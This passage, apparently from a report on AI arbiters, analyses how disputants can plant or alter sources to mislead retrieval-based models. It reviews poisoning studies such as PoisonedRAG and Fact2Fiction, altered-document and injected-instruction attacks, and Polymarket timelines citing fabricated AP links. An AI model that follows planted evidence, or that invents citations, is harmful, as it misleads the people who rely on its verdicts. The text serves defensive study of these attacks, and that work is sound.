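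The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well handle dates and contract terms better, though no model can use a page that its search doesn't return. A model that writes its own follow-up queries might have detected that ten old forecasts could not settle the question about the S&P 500.

An AI system can also cite a source that doesn't exist. In August 2026 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, at Columbia University, published an examination of the AI-written news timelines that Polymarket shows beside its contracts. According to CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026), the centre downloaded more than 65,000 entries from 152 markets, each with at least $1 million at stake. It sent 353 web addresses that the timelines had presented as Associated Press stories to the news agency, whose spokesperson confirmed that none was authentic.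 One entry was a false report that the American politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president in 2028.

There was about one invented Associated Press address for every 180 entries, but the errors were concentrated in markets on elections. The timelines play no role in how a market resolves, as stated in a notice beside them. Their errors are still relevant to arbiters, because a person who reviews an arbiter's draft award may rely on its citations much as a bettor relies on a timeline.

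A program can catch an invented address by trying to open it, but a real page credited to the wrong publisher is harder to catch. One entry in Polymarket's timeline credited the Financial Times with reporting that the United States and Iran had reached a deal, but the link led to a site in a pro-Russian network called Pravda. The newspaper had written that the two countries were "edging closer" to an agreement, and the Pravda site had turned this into a completed deal. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to compare the address with the named publisher and then read the original article.

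### Open web or chosen collection

Prediction-market studies seldom compare the same model with and without search. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, using claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They tested 15 models in all and used 6,137 claims for the comparisons with web search.

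The measure was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, let *P* be the share of a model's uses of that rating that were correct, and *R* the share of claims with that rating that the model identified. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and macro F1 is its average over the six ratings. Without search, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and that of the smaller GPT-4o mini by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it. More than 60 percent of the two GPT models' answers cited a web page, while Gemini's hardly ever did, so access to a search engine evidently does not guarantee that a model will use it well.

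DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models a curated collection of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. For each claim, a program picked out the most similar summaries and passed them to the model. GPT-4o reached 0.90 this way without searching the web. However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the six most similar summaries included the one on the claim itself 98 percent of the time. A model could therefore score well by doing little more than recognizing the right summary and copying the verdict. If PolitiFact had rated a claim wrongly, copying the mistake would have counted as a success.

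Some of the gain from web search has the same origin. When GPT-4o searched the web without the summaries, 46 percent of its answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim being checked. In *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, Quelle and Bovet (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with PolitiFact's pages removed from the search results. According to DeVerna and colleagues, search still improved results in that study when the models only had to separate true claims from false ones. On the full six-point scale, accuracy ranged from 0 to 86 percent depending on the rating, even with search. These were much older models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

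Search brought most of GPT-4o's improvement, adding 0.50, while the summaries added a further 0.16. But PolitiFact had already published a verdict on every claim in the test, so the result does not show how much search would help with a claim that nobody has checked. The chosen collection made it nearly certain that the model would see the answer because it included the verdict. A court or arbitration provider could not include a verdict for an undecided dispute.

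A more realistic collection for an arbiter would hold primary records, such as weather data, share prices and registers of certificates. Kota similarly proposes sending a question about a bitcoin price straight to a price database instead of a general search engine. The thesis does not test this, but the case for it is good. A table of daily closing values would have answered the question about the S&P 500, on which ten web pages misled three models. For the roof, a direct connection to the testing body's register would probably help more than a better web search, if the register records when each certificate began.

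## What counts as planting a source

A party plants a source when it causes a page or document to exist or change, intends an arbiter to find the result, and hides or blurs its own part. Suppose the roofer asks a friend with a trade blog to write that the substitute membrane received its certificate in March. The friend publishes the article without mentioning the roofer, who hopes an arbiter will find it. The article is then a planted source.

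The article would be a planted source even if the certificate existed, because the definition does not require the content to be false. An arbiter that found the article would count the roofer and the blogger as two people vouching for the certificate, although both claims came from the roofer.

People planted sources to mislead human judges long before AI arbiters existed. *Seeding Science, Courting Conclusions* (Freudenburg, 2005) describes a large corporation that faced a multibillion-dollar court judgment. It quietly paid well-known scientists to write for peer-reviewed journals so that it could cite their articles as unbiased science in an appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court. Freudenburg suspects that the company had the most influence when it encouraged the scientists to think of themselves as independent. A source can therefore count as planted even if its author believes what it says.

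The details match Exxon's appeal over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Grist's *Academics Up in Arms Over Exxon-Funded Research* reports that the company hired at least nine academics, who published 13 papers. Exxon then cited such articles to contest a $5.3 billion punitive damages award, without mentioning that it had paid for them.

### Exhibits, publicity and other kinds of attack

A party can file a document openly instead of planting it. If the roofer submits the blog article as an exhibit and explains that he asked for it, the arbiter knows whose evidence it is and the owner can respond to it. If he submits it without that explanation, he is still hiding his part in it, as Exxon did.

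Ordinary publicity doesn't meet the second condition, because a manufacturer that praises its membrane is addressing customers. Covert publicity comes closer to planting. In Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, the head of a search-marketing agency warns that companies could pay for or coordinate posts on forums and review sites to make a competitor look worse in AI answers. Such posts target shoppers but would mislead an arbiter just as badly. The second condition therefore helps decide whether a company tampered with a dispute, but it matters little when judging how far an arbiter should believe what it finds.

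Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing and placing content so that AI search tools cite it. A manufacturer that adds test figures and references to its own product page is doing honest GEO, since any reader can see whose page it is. But this openness doesn't necessarily make a page more likely to be retrieved. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) compared 894 relevant pages that ChatGPT retrieved while answering difficult questions with 4,153 relevant ones that it did not. Pages that clearly showed who published them and when had about 12 percent lower odds of retrieval, after adjustment for 14 other features. This is only a correlation, but it gives someone planting a source no reason to expect that hiding their name will make the page harder to find.

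Prompt injection is text in a document that gives the model instructions, whereas a planted source gives it evidence. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research, treats the two as different kinds of attack. Injection works because a model receives its task and the untrusted text in the same language. A planted source can mislead even a model that follows its operator's instructions perfectly, and a filter that removed every hidden instruction would leave the blogger's article untouched. A single document can contain both injected instructions and planted evidence.

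In training-data poisoning, someone publishes false material in the hope that a developer will train a future model on it. This is a poor way to win a single dispute, because the party can't know whether the developer will collect the material or when the arbiter's operator will adopt the new model. A planted page, by contrast, can take effect as soon as a search returns it.

### Five hard cases

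Suppose the manufacturer sets up what looks like an independent roofing news site and accurately reports there that the testing body certified the membrane in March. If it does so with a dispute in mind, it is planting a source, even though the report is accurate. The accuracy affects only how much harm the planting does.

If an employee corrects the company's Wikipedia article from an anonymous account because a dispute is coming, the company has planted a source, even if the old text was wrong. It has not planted one if the employee requests the correction on the article's discussion page and names the employer, because nothing is hidden. An anonymous correction is also not planting if the company simply disliked the error and expected no dispute, although readers might still object to the anonymity.

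A sponsored study that discloses its funding is not a planted source, provided the disclosure reaches the arbiter. *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping* (Epstein and Clarke, 2010) discusses the Supreme Court's 2008 decision on punitive damages in the Exxon Valdez case. In a footnote, the Court listed several studies of jury awards and declined to rely on them because Exxon had partly funded them. The justices could do this only because they knew about the funding. An AI arbiter that searches for sources may receive just the passages that best match its query, and these are unlikely to include the acknowledgment of funding. The sponsor is to blame for the arbiter missing the disclosure only if it was counting on that to happen.

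Suppose a customer claims a refund, and the company then shortens the refund period on its terms page from 30 days to 14. Everyone knows the company wrote the page, but it can still hide its part by disguising when it made the change. If the page still carries last year's date, the arbiter will probably take the new terms for the ones the customer accepted, and the company has met the third condition. If the page instead gives the date of the change and links to the earlier version, the company has been open about it.

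The last example is a page written years earlier in case of litigation. It can count as planting even if the author has no particular arbiter or opponent in mind, as long as they expect that somebody will one day have to decide the question. A manufacturer that foresees complaints would be planting if it published favourable durability reports through an apparently independent institute long before any roof leaked. Publishing the same reports under its own name would not be planting, but their early date would add little to their value, because the manufacturer, unlike the roofer when he photographed the hailstones, had a reason to exaggerate from the start.

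### Whether planting the truth wrongs the other side

Suppose the owner really did agree to the substitute membrane by phone, but the roofer can't prove it. At the roofer's request, the trade blog reports that the owner approved the substitute in April, without saying where the information came from. The arbiter believes the report and rules for the roofer.

On one view, the owner has no complaint. The arbiter reached the right answer, and the owner lost only the chance to profit from a false denial. The roofer had already told the truth in his filing, but the arbiter discounted it because he had an interest. The blog only made up for that undeserved discount. Epstein and Clarke's criticism of the Exxon footnote lends this view some support. They argue that courts shouldn't reject research solely because an interested party paid for it, and that rejecting it on those grounds gives researchers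 a reason to hide their funding. But they also want research to be transparent, and would be deeply troubled by researchers who kept their funding secret.

The opposing view starts from what the arbiter could know. The roofer could have arranged the same article if he had been lying, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. Suppose the arbiter began with even odds, mistook the blogger for an independent witness, and gave the article a likelihood ratio of 9. The arbiter's probability that the owner agreed then rose from 50 to 90 percent. It should have stayed at 50 percent, where the roofer loses because he has the burden of proof.

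If the roofer is telling the truth in 50 of 100 disputes like this one, and every roofer arranges an article, the arbiter rules for all 100 roofers and 50 owners lose money they did not owe. Allowing people to plant only true statements would not prevent this, because the parties disagree about what is true, and many of the roofers with a false claim will sincerely remember an agreement.

True statements can also mislead when they are reported selectively. Freudenburg and his colleagues describe an "asymmetry of scientific challenge", in which an organized industry has reason to pay for good research that questions unwelcome findings, but little reason to question the welcome ones. Every paper may be accurate while the literature as a whole favours the industry. Freudenburg's example is a trial of the painkiller Celebrex, sponsored by its manufacturer. A leading medical journal published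 favourable results from the first six months, but by his account the less favourable full-year results never appeared. A front site would mislead in the same way if it reported every test a membrane passed and none that it failed.

The second view is more persuasive. Even a lying owner is entitled to make the roofer prove his claim with evidence of known origin, because honest owners depend on the same protection. But the truth of the statement should affect the remedy. If a recording of the call later proved it true, reversing the award would leave the owner with money he owed the roofer, so it would make more sense to penalize the roofer for planting the article and let the award stand.

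### What a disputant has that a propagandist lacks

Much of the research on false web pages and AI concerns propaganda, whose writers usually can't know who will ask a question or how they will phrase it. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported the false claim, and 8 percent cited the pro-Russian Pravda network. Almost all the Pravda citations came from narrow prompts about details that few reputable outlets had covered.

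From a small study, Alyukov and colleagues conclude that such propaganda reaches users only when they ask a highly specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards also fail. They therefore expect ordinary users to encounter it rarely. Arbitration routinely involves highly specific questions about poorly covered topics, so their reasoning is much less reassuring there.

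A disputant also knows the exact claim that the arbiter has to check, and can write a page that answers it. Guerra and colleagues published one page of invented material on each of 56 obscure subjects and then questioned three AI search tools. The material appeared in 28.6 percent of ChatGPT's answers to neutral questions, and in 39.3 percent when each question included two phrases from the page. That is only six more answers out of 56, but the other two tools also showed increases, though smaller ones. Guerra and colleagues assume that a propagandist has already persuaded somebody to look up the subject. A disputant doesn't have to persuade anyone, because the arbiter must investigate the claim anyway and will take many of its search terms from the filings.

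A disputant can also plant a page before a claim is filed. The roofer knew in April that he had used a different membrane, while the owner may not have thought about certificates until the roof leaked. New pages take time to reach search tools, so a side that foresees the dispute has an advantage over one that learns of it only when the other side files. A page that predates the filing also looks less suspicious.

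Sometimes a party can choose where the arbiter will look. A supplier's standard contract might make its own website the deciding source on whether a product has a certificate. Freudenburg cites the legal scholar Marc Galanter's work on "repeat players", parties that often appear in court and can shape its procedures, for example by settling cases that might set an unfavourable precedent. A company that signs thousands of contracts can similarly draft the clause on sources once and benefit from it in every later dispute. A bettor who can edit the page that a prediction-market contract names as its source has a similar advantage, since that page doesn't have to compete with any others.

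A disputant needs to influence only one decision, so it doesn't need a campaign as large as the one described in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in which Kremlin-linked stories spread through so many fringe outlets that AI systems eventually repeated them. But a disputant also gets only one chance. In the main experiment by Guerra and colleagues, the invented material appeared in 31 percent of answers across all questions. If an arbiter ran three searches and each had an independent 31 percent chance of finding the page, at least one would find it 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.69³). The real figure is probably lower, because if one search misses the page, the others are likely to miss it too. Guerra and colleagues also measured only whether the material appeared in an answer, and it could appear without changing a decision.

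A disputant who plants a source is easy to suspect. The owner knows whether he agreed to the substitute, and knows that any article about the call must have originated with the roofer or himself. Propagandists seldom face such a well-informed opponent. But the owner's knowledge protects him only if he sees the article before the award, and such knowledge offers much less protection in a large prediction market, where thousands of people may profit from the same answer.

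### Data voids

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) originally defined a data void as a search term for which the relevant material is limited, non-existent or deeply problematic. Golebiewski worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, and boyd was a researcher at Microsoft and the institute Data & Society. One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 inhabitants. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather, directory and property sites generate automatically for every American town. Golebiewski and boyd judged that somebody could fairly easily get a new website onto that page. The site would then reach nearly everyone who searched for the town, because fewer than 3 percent of Bing queries led to the second page. Similarly, a model that reads only the top five or ten results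 doesn't see anything ranked lower.

In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalls that search engines at the time never indicated to users that there was too little information, because their designers had built them to return something. That design is bad for an arbiter, because an empty result about the phone call would rightly have left the arbiter's odds almost unchanged, but a planted article gives it something to cite.

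Some data voids open briefly after a news event. When a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, people posted false claims that linked him to the left-wing Antifa movement. Golebiewski and boyd report that within hours these claims had influenced the first page of search results, before reliable reporting could displace them. A prediction market that settles soon after an event could face the same problem.

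Small private disputes are more like Harrold-Oklaunion, where the void is permanent. Hardly any outsider has a reason to write about one warehouse roof, and each detail the arbiter adds to its query, such as a street, a month or a product code, leaves fewer genuine pages that match. The void can include even the hail, because many pages may cover the storm of 12 May but probably none covers hail on this roof.

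A party can worsen the data void through its choice of words. The later version of Golebiewski and boyd's report adds "strategic new terms", which manipulators invent and surround with their own material, and "fragmented concepts", where searches for different names for related ideas return different pages. If the roofer's filing uses a dealer's trade name for the membrane instead of the manufacturer's product code, the arbiter's search may find the dealer's pages and miss the testing body's register.

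*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) treats its count of voids in Google's results as a lower bound for web search, partly because Google has worked publicly on the reliability of its rankings. A count based on the queries in private disputes would probably be much higher. Digiday quotes a marketing executive who doubts that anyone can easily change how AI tools describe an established brand, because the tools combine reviews, news coverage and many other sources. He may be right about established brands, but the tools have little coverage to combine for a product such as an obscure roofing membrane.

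### The open web and the shared document store

Data voids also occur in the closed collections that some arbiters search, such as a company's project files or a database of case documents. Golebiewski and boyd found them on social media platforms, where a search typically covers only what users have posted there. Wei and colleagues' survey includes many studies of retrieval poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters documents in a searched collection. The practical conditions for planting a poisoned document differ between the web and a closed collection, but in both, the document works only if the search returns it and the model then gives the answer the attacker wants.

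| | Open web | Shared document store |
|---|---|---|
| Who can add a document | Almost anyone | People with permission, who may work for a party |
| What it takes to become searchable | A search company has to find and index the page | Often just saving the file |
| Competing documents | From none to millions | Usually few on any one question |
| Evidence of who wrote it | Often only what the page states | Often an account name and time in a log |
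| Who can inspect it | Anyone, including the other side | Perhaps only one party and the arbiter |

A planted document is generally easier to make searchable in a store than on the web. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, none of the pages on new, unpromoted sites appeared in any answer. A file in a project archive doesn't face that obstacle. An arbiter may also trust the archive more than the web, because most of the archive consists of ordinary working papers that people wrote before they had any reason to argue.

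An attacker with permission to edit can exploit that trust by altering a genuine file. Suppose that after the leak, the roofer's project manager adds a line to the April pages of the site diary saying the owner agreed by phone. The true entries around it, about deliveries and weather, make the line more credible. It meets all three conditions because the manager has disguised when he wrote it. An entry with its real date would only be his account of the call. People who control an archive can also delete an awkward email. Deletion doesn't fit the definition of planting, but it may help the planted line succeed. The roofer could hardly remove the weather service's record from the web.

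A store can also make planting easier to detect. If its log shows that someone changed the April diary in June, the owner has better evidence than he would usually get about a web page. But the log helps little if the roofer's company controls it, or if neither the owner nor the arbiter sees it. A neutral provider can reduce the risk by labelling every upload with the party that supplied it, which makes the document much like an ordinary exhibit, but this fails if the search system passes the text to the model without the label.

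## Laboratory experiments with poisoned evidence

Researchers can measure the effect of planted sources by adding false documents to an AI system's evidence and comparing its verdicts before and after. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) points out that most research on automated fact-checking assumes that nobody has tampered with the documents. The systems in the experiments below answer questions or check claims rather than settle disputes, but they closely resemble a searching arbiter because they find documents, read the top few and give an answer.

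### Two conditions for a poisoned document

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a poisoned document must meet if it is to make a model give the attacker's false answer to a target question. The retrieval condition is that the document ranks high enough in the search results for that question to reach the model. The generation condition is that the model gives the false answer when it reads the document alone. A document that meets both conditions can still fail, because the model usually reads genuine documents too.

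The two conditions can conflict. A document that only repeats the question will rank very high, but it contains nothing to lead the model to answer *R*. Zou and colleagues therefore built each poisoned text from two parts, one that matched the question and one that supported the false answer.

They tested this on 100 questions from each of three standard sets. Each set came with a collection of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. For each question they added five poisoned texts, without knowing which retrieval program the system used. The model read the five highest-ranked texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 91 to 99 percent of the questions, depending on the set.

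Simpler attacks show what each condition contributes. On the Natural Questions dataset, copies of the question took all five places but produced the false answer only 3 percent of the time. False passages without the matching part took about half the places and succeeded 69 percent of the time. The combined texts took 96 percent of the places and succeeded 97 percent of the time. On the HotpotQA dataset, the false passages ranked so well by themselves that the matching part added nothing. Likewise, a disputant who writes directly about an obscure claim may need no special technique for a search to find their text.

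These success rates are less informative about how a model weighs false evidence against true evidence. The researchers added five texts and the model read five, so it rarely saw a genuine one. The attack succeeded less often when the system read more than five texts. Its success rate was also lower against two more elaborate retrieval systems (73 to 87 percent) and against an agent that could search repeatedly (52 to 72 percent).

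Knowing the exact wording of the question helped the attacker only moderately. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions after writing the poisoned texts, the attack still succeeded 79 to 93 percent of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack meant to work on related questions as well. The models in the 2024 experiments are now several generations old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. The two conditions still apply to any system that retrieves texts before it answers.

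### Claims with no competing evidence

An earlier study, *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (Du, Bosselut and Manning, 2022), tested three of the leading systems of the time built specifically to check claims. It used FEVER, a large set of claims that a system must check against Wikipedia and label as supported, refuted, or lacking enough information. For each claim, the researchers generated ten articles with GROVER, a program that writes imitation news, and made them available to the systems.

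| System | Refuted claims: accuracy before and after | Claims without enough information: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | 74.0% → 39.6% | 72.1% → 17.5% |
| KGAT | 72.5% → 42.5% | 69.0% → 15.6% |
| MLA | 78.7% → 71.8% | 73.1% → 31.9% |

Accuracy fell steadily as synthetic sentences made up more of the retrieved evidence. A single synthetic sentence cut CorefBERT's overall accuracy from 73.1 percent to 34.8 percent, and with no limit on the number of such sentences, it fell to 28.6 percent.

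The false sentences did this damage mostly by misleading the systems, not by pushing out useful evidence. When Du and colleagues put random Wikipedia sentences in the same places, KGAT lost only 7 to 8 percentage points. With the false sentences, it lost 30 points on refuted claims and 53 on claims without enough information.

All three systems were most vulnerable where Wikipedia had nothing that contradicted the fake articles. Du and colleagues connect this with data voids, like the one around the phone call between the roofer and the owner. A system that believes a planted article in a data void isn't reasoning badly from what it has read, since every document on the subject agrees.

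Ordinary web pages were much less harmful. Du and colleagues also collected 74 million passages from online news that shared keywords with the claims. Adding these lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, whereas GROVER's articles lowered it by more than 40 on the same two systems. Few of the news articles addressed the exact claim, while GROVER had been given it as a headline. This supports the view that a disputant, who knows what the arbiter will check, is more dangerous than general misinformation on the same subject. However, the result somewhat overstates the attack's strength, because in about a fifth of cases GROVER copied the claim into its article.

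A person reviewing an arbiter's draft may not recognize planted text by its style. Du and colleagues showed paid online workers five pieces of evidence for each of 1,000 claims and asked which ones a machine had written. The workers caught 23.6 percent of the poisoned sentences, and fewer than half the sentences they flagged were poisoned. They were lay readers and weren't asked to check the facts, so an arbitrator who followed up each citation should do better. But the poisoned text was written by GROVER, a program from 2019, and anyone planting a source today can use a far more fluent one.

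The attack failed against true claims. Accuracy on these rose slightly, from 86.2 to 87.5 percent for KGAT, because GROVER often wrote passages that failed to contradict the claim, or even supported it. Prompted to write that the singer Bessie Smith was a vegetarian, for example, it produced text about singing. This seems to be a weakness of GROVER rather than a protection for true claims, since later attacks with better models also caused true claims to be labeled as refuted.

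Du and colleagues also kept the genuine Wikipedia articles and added a sentence that restated the false claim. CorefBERT's accuracy fell to 32.6 percent, nearly as low as with whole invented articles. The addition was crude, but it had the advantage of appearing in a real document, as would a line about the phone call if the roofer's project manager added one to the site diary.

### Systems that split a claim into questions

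Newer fact-checkers divide a claim into smaller questions and search separately for each one, which gives some protection against poisoned evidence. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses the claim that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker might plant a text in which friends of Connery confirm the letter. But if the system also searches for the first publisher of the story, it finds a satirical website, which makes the friends' testimony irrelevant.

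In Fact2Fiction, the attack that He and colleagues designed, the attacker counters this by guessing the smaller questions and preparing false evidence for each. The attacker first submits the claim, reads the explanation that the fact-checker publishes with its verdict, and then concentrates the false evidence on the points that decided the verdict.

The researchers tested the attack on two systems, DEFAME and InFact, both running on the small model GPT-4o mini. Each claim came with an average of 823 genuine items of evidence collected through Google. The researchers added 1 to 8 percent as many poisoned items, or roughly 8 to 66, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the verdict from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse.

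| Attack | DEFAME, 1% | DEFAME, 8% | InFact, 1% | InFact, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the false verdict | 17.8% | 18.2% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Injected instruction | 19.3% | 21.2% | 16.1% | 13.9% |
| False passages | 24.5% | 42.4% | 31.8% | 43.4% |
| PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 45.3% |
| Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 63.6% | 46.0% | 59.9% |

Splitting the claim did help against the older attack. With 8 percent poisoning, PoisonedRAG reversed 57.4 percent of verdicts on a basic system that searched only for the whole claim, 12 to 15 points more than on the other two. Splitting gave almost no advantage against Fact2Fiction, which reversed 65.7 percent of the basic system's verdicts. An operator who relies on sub-questions for safety is therefore assuming that the attacker won't anticipate them. In a dispute about a certificate, an attacker can easily guess that the system will check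 who issued it, when, and for which product.

A fact checker can be misled even when most of the evidence it retrieves is genuine. With 1 percent poisoning, about a quarter of the evidence InFact retrieved was false, compared with 65 percent for DEFAME, yet Fact2Fiction reversed slightly more of InFact's verdicts than of DEFAME's. The attack's success evidently depends a lot on which sub-question the false items answer. When He and colleagues spread the same small number of items evenly over the sub-questions, the success rate against InFact fell from 46.0 to 33.6 percent.

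The published explanation helped the attacker mainly to decide where to put those few items. An arbitration service that keeps its draft confidential doesn't give disputants this help, but a prediction-market resolver would if it posted a provisional answer with reasons and then waited for challenges. Keeping those reasons secret, however, would also make it harder for honest bettors to find mistakes.

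The headline figures need some caution. He and colleagues tested each system only on claims it had already judged correctly, which isolates the effect of the attack but leaves out the system's ordinary errors. They describe the attack as effective whatever the underlying model, but at 1 percent poisoning its success against DEFAME fell to about 25 percent when DEFAME ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. They also report two success rates for PoisonedRAG in what appears to be the same set-up, 33.5 percent in the main results and 25.2 percent in an appendix. That difference is nearly as large as Fact2Fiction's lead over PoisonedRAG in that set-up, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

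### One, two or three poisoned documents

In most of these results, the number of false documents the model received depended on what the search returned. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, set that number directly and used newer models. Their benchmark has 638 claims about politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday life, taken from fact-checkers, news outlets and official bodies. A model proposed one of six verdicts for each claim (true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or uncertain), and human annotators confirmed or corrected it.

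For every claim the system received three documents, of which the researchers replaced none, one, two or all three. They used four kinds of replacement:

- **Invented passages** are fluent, misleading texts that a language model writes about the claim.
- **PoisonedRAG-style passages** are false texts that argue for a particular wrong verdict.
- **Altered documents** are real news reports or institutional pages in which a name, quantity, date or causal link has changed.
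- **Injected instructions** pose as an official document and tell the system to ignore the other evidence and return a given verdict.

Two models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each judged the claims by four methods. In the direct method, the model judges the claim once, based on the documents. In RAFTS, it writes one argument for the claim and one against it, then decides between them. In SAFE, it breaks the claim into facts and checks each one. In STEEL, it assesses the evidence in several stages before reaching a verdict.

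Even without poisoning, the best combination of model and method, STEEL on GPT-5.4, chose exactly the right verdict for only 53.9 percent of claims. The following averages, calculated from Wang and colleagues' results, cover all eight combinations.

| Kind of replacement | None replaced | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 50.8% | 41.5% | 32.6% | 14.6% |
| Invented passages | 50.8% | 38.0% | 28.2% | 11.6% |
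| PoisonedRAG-style passages | 50.8% | 32.3% | 28.3% | 12.2% |
| Altered documents | 50.8% | 28.2% | 20.6% | 9.2% |

Altered documents did the most harm at every level. With all three altered, average accuracy was 9.2 percent, below the roughly 17 percent expected from choosing randomly among six verdicts. The documents had steered the systems away from the right answer as well as depriving them of it. The first altered document accounted for more than half of the total fall in accuracy, even though the other two documents were still genuine.

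An altered document is probably so effective because nearly everything in it is right. Someone inventing an article about the membrane has to make up a plausible author, occasion and testing body. A copy of the real certificate already has these, and changing "May" to "March" alters only the detail that decides the case. A model that looks for bad style or odd sources won't find either.

Part of the fall may come from losing a genuine document, since each poisoned document replaced a genuine one. Wang and colleagues did not measure this effect by testing the systems on two genuine documents alone. Du and colleagues' experiment with random sentences suggests that the effect is small, though their systems were very different.

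### Why the method matters

The choice of method made a large difference, and the more elaborate methods were often worse. The table gives exact accuracy on GPT-5.4.

| Method | No poisoning | One altered document | Three altered | One injected instruction | Three injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50.2% | 38.7% | 18.2% | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| RAFTS | 51.7% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% |
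| SAFE | 49.2% | 16.8% | 4.4% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| STEEL | 53.9% | 32.9% | 6.3% | 52.5% | 42.8% |

One altered document cut the score of RAFTS, which argues both sides of a claim before judging it, from 51.7 to 9.2 percent, but cut that of a single direct judgment only from 50.2 to 38.7 percent. This counts against the idea that making an arbiter argue both sides protects it. RAFTS may be more vulnerable because it has to build the best case it can for each side. A single false document then gives one side a well-sourced argument, which the judging step may treat as roughly equal to the genuine one.

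A second measure supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues also gave partial credit, so that rating a false claim "half true" earns 50 percent of the credit and rating it "mostly false" earns 75 percent. On this scale one altered document lowered RAFTS from 82.5 to 61.4, a serious fall but much smaller than on the first measure. This implies that its wrong verdicts earned about 57 percent of full credit on average, as they would if the method tended to choose middle ratings when its two arguments conflicted. When all three documents were false, RAFTS scored 51.0 and the direct method 37.2, so the same tendency made RAFTS's errors less extreme.

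A shift to a middle rating can still decide a dispute. The roofer has the burden of proof on the phone call, so an owner who planted one contrary document could win that point by lowering the arbiter's rating from "mostly true" to "half true", without convincing it that the roofer was lying.

The collapse of RAFTS also depended on the model. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one altered document lowered RAFTS from 49.8 to 31.5 percent and the direct method from 52.7 to 39.2 percent. RAFTS, which argues both sides, still did worse than direct judgment, but not disastrously. An operator would have to test a method on the model it intends to use.

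Resistance to injected instructions did not carry over to altered facts. When all three documents contained injected instructions, STEEL on GPT-5.4 scored 42.8 percent and the direct method 1.9 percent. When all three contained altered facts instead, STEEL scored 6.3 percent and the direct method 18.2 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute STEEL's resistance to injection to its stages, which can identify text that looks like an instruction and keep the final decision separate from the raw documents. An altered date passes through those stages as an ordinary fact. A vendor's claim that its arbiter resists prompt injection therefore does not show that it resists planted sources.

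Checking facts one at a time worked better than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues also scored the systems on 355 component facts. SAFE on GPT-5.4 judged 77.7 percent of these correctly without poisoning and 48.7 percent with one altered document, the best result of the four methods under that attack. Its accuracy on whole claims in the same condition was only 16.8 percent, so many of the errors may arise when the system combines its findings into one of six verdicts. An arbiter often needs only the component fact, such as the date on a certificate. However, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and clean evidence, SAFE processed about four times as much text per correct verdict as the direct method.

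### How far the results transfer to arbiters

Wang and colleagues gave the poisoned documents directly to the model, so their figures cover only the generation condition, which is whether a document misleads the model once retrieved. On the open web, an attacker must first get a page retrieved, so the chance of success is the probability of retrieval multiplied by the probability that a retrieved page changes the verdict. To use invented figures, if a planted page reached the arbiter in 30 percent of cases and changed the verdict in 40 percent of those, it would change 12 percent of verdicts overall. Measuring how often real planted pages are retrieved would require experiments on the live web. In a shared document store, the probability of retrieval may be close to one.

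*DRNOISE* (2026) tested whether an arbiter would find the truth if it could search beyond three documents. In its 100 tasks, agents ran their own searches over a fixed collection. One task asked which supplier had held a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of business records led to the correct supplier. The researchers then added one false document, a short trade-press review naming a different supplier, and left the rest of the collection unchanged.

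Accuracy fell from 81.7 to 15.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 88.7 to 1.0 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agents searched less after seeing a direct answer, and some kept that answer even after retrieving records that disproved it. In another agent framework, GPT-5.4 lost 48 percentage points instead of 66. The test is hard because the false document states its answer outright, while no true document does. An arbiter would face much the same problem if it had to piece together the roofer's dealings from invoices and delivery notes, but an easier one if it could open a testing body's register.

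For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four artificial webs with 15,476 articles in all, where several independent articles backed each true claim. When they put one false article at the top of the first search's results, GPT-5's accuracy on 587 questions fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, although it could search and read without limit. It rarely searched further when sources conflicted, and it remained confident in its wrong answers. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and few planted pages will reach the top position. Still, the result suggests that a model with access to good sources may not use them.

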